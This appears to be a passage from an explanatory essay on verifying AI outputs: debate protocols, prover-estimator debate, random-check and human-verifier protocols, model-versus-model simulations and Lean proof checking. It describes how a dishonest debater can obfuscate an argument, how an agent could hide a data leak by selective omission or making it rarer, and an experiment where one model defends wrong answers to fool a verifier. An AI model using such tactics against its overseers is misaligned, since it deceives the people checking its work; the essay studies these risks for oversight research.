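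This follows the structure of an example from Governatori and colleagues. In another of their examples, a player wins only by revealing everything, so neither withholding information nor revealing it is always best. A player with 30 private rules has more than a billion combinations to choose from. Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing what to reveal is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty comes from the private information, since players who knew all the rules could simply calculate who was right.

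The theorem gives the reviewer little protection. It concerns the worst case, and a dispute about one log may involve only a few rules. The agent doesn't always need to find the best move, because one well-chosen omission may be enough. The players in this game choose which of their genuine rules to reveal, so the theorem does not show that inventing a false rule is hard. An honest participant looking for the most convincing way to tell the truth would face the same difficulty.

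### What all-powerful debaters can establish

The theory of AI debate relies on a second AI to expose falsehoods. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proved that if two debaters with unlimited computing power play optimally, a judge with limited computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is working out who can force a win from a given position in a complicated board game.

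A judge can usually confirm much less by reading a single written argument than by watching a debate. For example, a complete winning strategy for a board game needs a reply to every possible move, so it would be far too long to read. In a debate, the opponent chooses one line of play, the honest debater answers it, and the judge only has to see who wins.

According to a 1992 theorem, a single prover can also convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, but only if the problem has an exact mathematical definition. The theorem can fail when the computation relies on a "black box", such as a person's judgment. The debate theorem still holds in that case, so it is more relevant to AI oversight.

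The judge has to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, Alice's result for it and the two inputs. For a computation with a million simple steps, the judge reads about 23 bits out of the million or more that Alice wrote. This works only if Bob can find the wrong step, and the theorem assumes he always can.

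### Debaters with limited computing power

Real AI systems have limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob points to an alleged mistake, and a person judges only that step, so the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

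People don't always agree, so another version treats each human judgment as a probability. For example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because she estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, several people examine the study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

In this version, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would reduce the chance of either error to about 2%.

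The number of human judgments now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in those judgments. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K points. For an argument of 10,000 steps, the method therefore saves work only if K is well below 100.

Alice also has to write an argument that a patient person could check in full. For the payment change, she would have to document what every piece of code does and why it is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very capable AI might solve some problems without being able to produce such an argument.

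### Obfuscated arguments

A debate could be much shorter if Alice split her claim into a few parts and Bob chose one to dispute. They would repeat this with the disputed part until the remaining claim was simple enough for a person to judge. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can defeat this method with an obfuscated argument, in which neither side can find the flaw.

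Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal a factor. Finding one may be practically impossible, which is why RSA encryption is secure. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Alice then divides whichever range he picks into smaller ranges.

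If each round has ten parts, only one of them false, and Bob has to guess which, he will follow the flaw through six rounds in one debate out of a million. The judge can't let Bob win just for insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any argument. This problem also arose in early experiments with debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob a different task. Instead of finding the mistake, he estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and Alice tries to show that his estimates are wrong:

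1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's first reward is higher the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice states whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely the parts are to be true, including how they depend on one another.
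4. Alice gains if Bob's new estimates imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named. She loses if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice picks one part as the next claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains if this shows that Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds count for more. Bob doesn't have to defend the opposite answer, so he resembles Dutilh Novaes's skeptic more than an ordinary debater.

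This deals with obfuscation because Alice can't profit from a flaw that she can't find either. Suppose she splits a false claim into five parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob estimates that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each part an 80% chance of being true and the whole claim no chance. If Alice picks a part that happens to be true, Bob's estimate is off by only 20 percentage points. If she obfuscates again, the next error is about 4 points.

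The main theorem limits what Alice can earn. In simplified form, with d for the number of rounds and ρ for how delicate her argument is:

honest Alice's expected reward ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

any Alice's average reward ≤ P(her answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

The first line, the completeness guarantee, holds on nearly all questions whatever Bob does, provided that Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable. The second line is the soundness guarantee. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her within this limit, and the error η shrinks as he uses more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 0.0625. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most 0.05 plus η, so an honest Alice earns more when η is below 0.0125.

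Training should therefore lead Alice to answer nearly all questions correctly, if Bob has time to adapt whenever she changes. The theorem doesn't guarantee the right verdict in any particular debate, such as the one about the payment change.

### Which arguments are stable

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

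For example, suppose that 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Overturning ten of the 40 would remove the majority. If somebody picked those ten at random, each of the 40 would have a 1 in 4 chance of being overturned, and the majority would certainly disappear, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs all its parts to be true is easier to overturn. If it has 20 parts and one picked at random is false, each part has a 1 in 20 chance of being the false one, and the whole claim is certainly false, so ρ is 20.

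"The log is safe" is a claim of this second kind, because one leaking route refutes it. If every split had 20 parts like this, an honest Alice could be sure of earning only 1/8,000 after two rounds, a very weak signal for training. "The log leaks" is much more stable, because one confirmed leak proves it regardless of the other parts.

If an argument is not stable, the protocol may reject it even though it is correct. Instability doesn't make false arguments easier to pass off, because the soundness guarantee doesn't require stability. For oversight, rejecting a correct argument is better than accepting a false one. But many mathematical proofs depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

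Some obstacles remain before anyone can rely on the theorem in training. The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the proof constructs him using a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the correct answers. The limit on Bob's computation also grows about eightfold for each extra part that Alice splits a claim into, so she can use only a few parts at a time. The original version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

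### One prover and random checks

Debate needs two AIs of similar ability, and at least one of them has to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi think these assumptions may be unrealistic and study what a verifier can achieve with a single prover. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can cover every task that relies on outside judgments. If the result depends on each of many unpredictable judgments, the verifier has to check them all.

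A shortcut is possible when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small share of the judgments are wrong. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols then works as follows:

1. The AI carries out the task and records every question it would need to ask a person, together with the answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
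3. It proves by a cryptographic method that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
4. The verifier chooses entries at random, and a person checks whether the answers are right.

If a result holds even when 5% of the answers are wrong, the AI can support a false result only by falsifying more than 5% of the record. If the verifier checks 59 random entries, the chance of missing all the false ones is below 5%, whether the record has a thousand entries or a million. The fingerprint and the cryptographic proof are secure only against an AI limited to realistic computing power.

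Chen and colleagues argue that a result based on human judgment ought to be robust anyway, since people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This wouldn't help with the claim that the log is safe. If 20 routes lead into the log, one wrong answer is enough to hide a leak. If three people are asked about each route, two wrong answers out of 60 are enough, provided they are about the same route.

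They also cover judgments that follow a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at relatively few points, so one random check is very likely to expose a false record. Human judgment presumably can't be encoded this way, though a database can. Both kinds of protocol also assume the verifier has a description of the task. Chen and colleagues leave practical tests to future work.

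### Checks that a person carries out

In most of these protocols, human judgment defines the right answer, and an algorithm acts as the verifier. Zhang and colleagues make the human the verifier and allow for mistakes in checking. They call the exchange "deliberation", but in argumentation theory it would count as examination, because nobody is choosing between plans. The claim stays fixed, and if the AI revises its answer, a new review begins.

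The human has a limited number of rounds and keeps an evidence score, which starts at 1. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. A passed check multiplies the score by 1/q̄, where:

q̄ = 1 − c × (1 − q)

Here q is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest probability that the human performs the check correctly. The human accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% false-acceptance target, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

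Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems:

- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the human accepts it with probability at most δ, however the AI adapts its answers.
- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the AI is honest, the human accepts it with probability at least a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K. K is the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold, and each a is the lowest probability that the AI gives an adequate answer in that round.

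In the first theorem, each check is like a bet. When the claim is false, the bet is fair at best, so the score doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only such bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

The number of checks needed depends on how likely each one is to expose an error. Suppose a log is safe only if it meets 20 requirements, and it fails one of them. A reviewer who draws requirements at random, and may draw the same one twice, has a 5% chance of finding the failure on each draw. The reviewer would need 59 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), so reading all 20 requirements would be quicker.

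Freivalds' test of matrix products is much more efficient. To check whether matrices A and B multiply to C, the verifier draws a random list t of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Bt) equals Ct. If C has one wrong entry, in its second column, the two sides differ whenever the second number in t is 1, which happens half the time. If C has more wrong entries, the test still catches the error at least half the time. Five passes are therefore enough, since the chance that they all miss an error is at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

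More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. The last column assumes that the reviewer performs each check correctly 98% of the time and that the AI's answers are always adequate:

| Method | Checks for a 5% target, if the reviewer makes no mistakes | Chance that a true claim survives with 98% reliable checking |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from 20 requirements at random | 59 | About 30% |
| Read all 20 requirements | 20 | About 67% |
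| Freivalds' test | 5 | About 90% |

Zhang and colleagues' formula also accounts for the reviewer's mistakes on the other side, which raises 59 to 60 and leaves 5 unchanged. Reading everything once does better on both errors than random draws, because a reviewer who is 98% reliable would miss the failed requirement only 2% of the time.

Several small checks can also be better than one large one. In an example with assumed levels of human reliability, multiplying two matrices directly limits false acceptance to 6.2%, while five Freivalds tests with the same total effort limit it to 3.3%, which meets the 5% target. Direct multiplication would also meet the target if it were only half as mentally demanding as assumed.

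For the payment change, reading random log entries is a weak way to find a rare leak. If only refunds add addresses and refunds make up 2% of entries, the reviewer would need to read 149 entries to reach the 5% target. An agent that wanted to hide a leak could make it even rarer. A program that searches every entry for known customer addresses would be a better check, although it would cover only entries that already exist.

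c and a are harder to justify than q. The human has to be reliable even if the AI presents accurate information in a confusing way, so an average success rate from a study would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

### Simulations without fixed checks

The simulations used one model to answer and defend multiple-choice questions and a second to accept, reject or challenge the answers. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's initial answer without revision. GPQA Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions, and the subset of Humanity's Last Exam contains 513 even harder ones.

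| Answering model and verifier | Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 38% (3 of 8) | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 37% | 73% |

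On GPQA Diamond, answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge to challenge them. In another test, Sonnet deliberately defended wrong answers to the GPQA questions, and Haiku accepted 6.1% of them. The rate was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defense convincing, but the difference could be due to chance.

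These results show how an ordinary exchange of questions and answers performs when the verifiers run no checks with known error rates and use no threshold, so they don't test the theorems. Even the low acceptance rates for deliberate falsehoods apply only to two simple instructions, whereas the soundness theorem covers every strategy.

### When a program checks the proof

A proof checker such as Lean is the limiting case. The program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Unless the program has a bug, an invalid derivation cannot pass, so one check is enough and the author's honesty doesn't matter.

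In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both come with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Lean can check whether the derivations are valid, so nobody needs to question the models to find out.

People still need to establish that the formal statement means what they think it means. In ordinary language, the theorem is that no method using only polynomially many additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square matrix. The formal version depends on exact definitions of the permanent, the size of a computation and the numbers involved. If any of these were wrong, Lean could accept a correct proof of a different statement. Zhang and colleagues likewise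 note that their own guarantees cover only the claim as formalized.

Dialogue is useful here. A mathematician could ask what the formal definition gives for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The permanent is ad + bc, so an answer of ad − bc would mean the definition describes the determinant instead. A second AI could look for other cases where the definitions give unexpected results. The participants might also try to prove in Lean that the two companies' statements are equivalent. A proof would make an accidental slip in one of them less likely.

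Formal and informal versions of a theorem can differ even when nobody intends to mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a Lean version of their 2023 theorem about variable human judgments. The Lean version uses an outside source of random numbers, whereas in the paper the debaters generate them together. Some of the constants also differ, and they tell readers to trust the ones in the Lean version when in doubt.

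For the payment change, a formal proof could show that the log records only order numbers, whatever the input, which random checks could not establish. But the reviewer wants to know whether the log exposes customer data. The support firm can turn an order number into a name, and no proof about the agent's code alone could reveal that.
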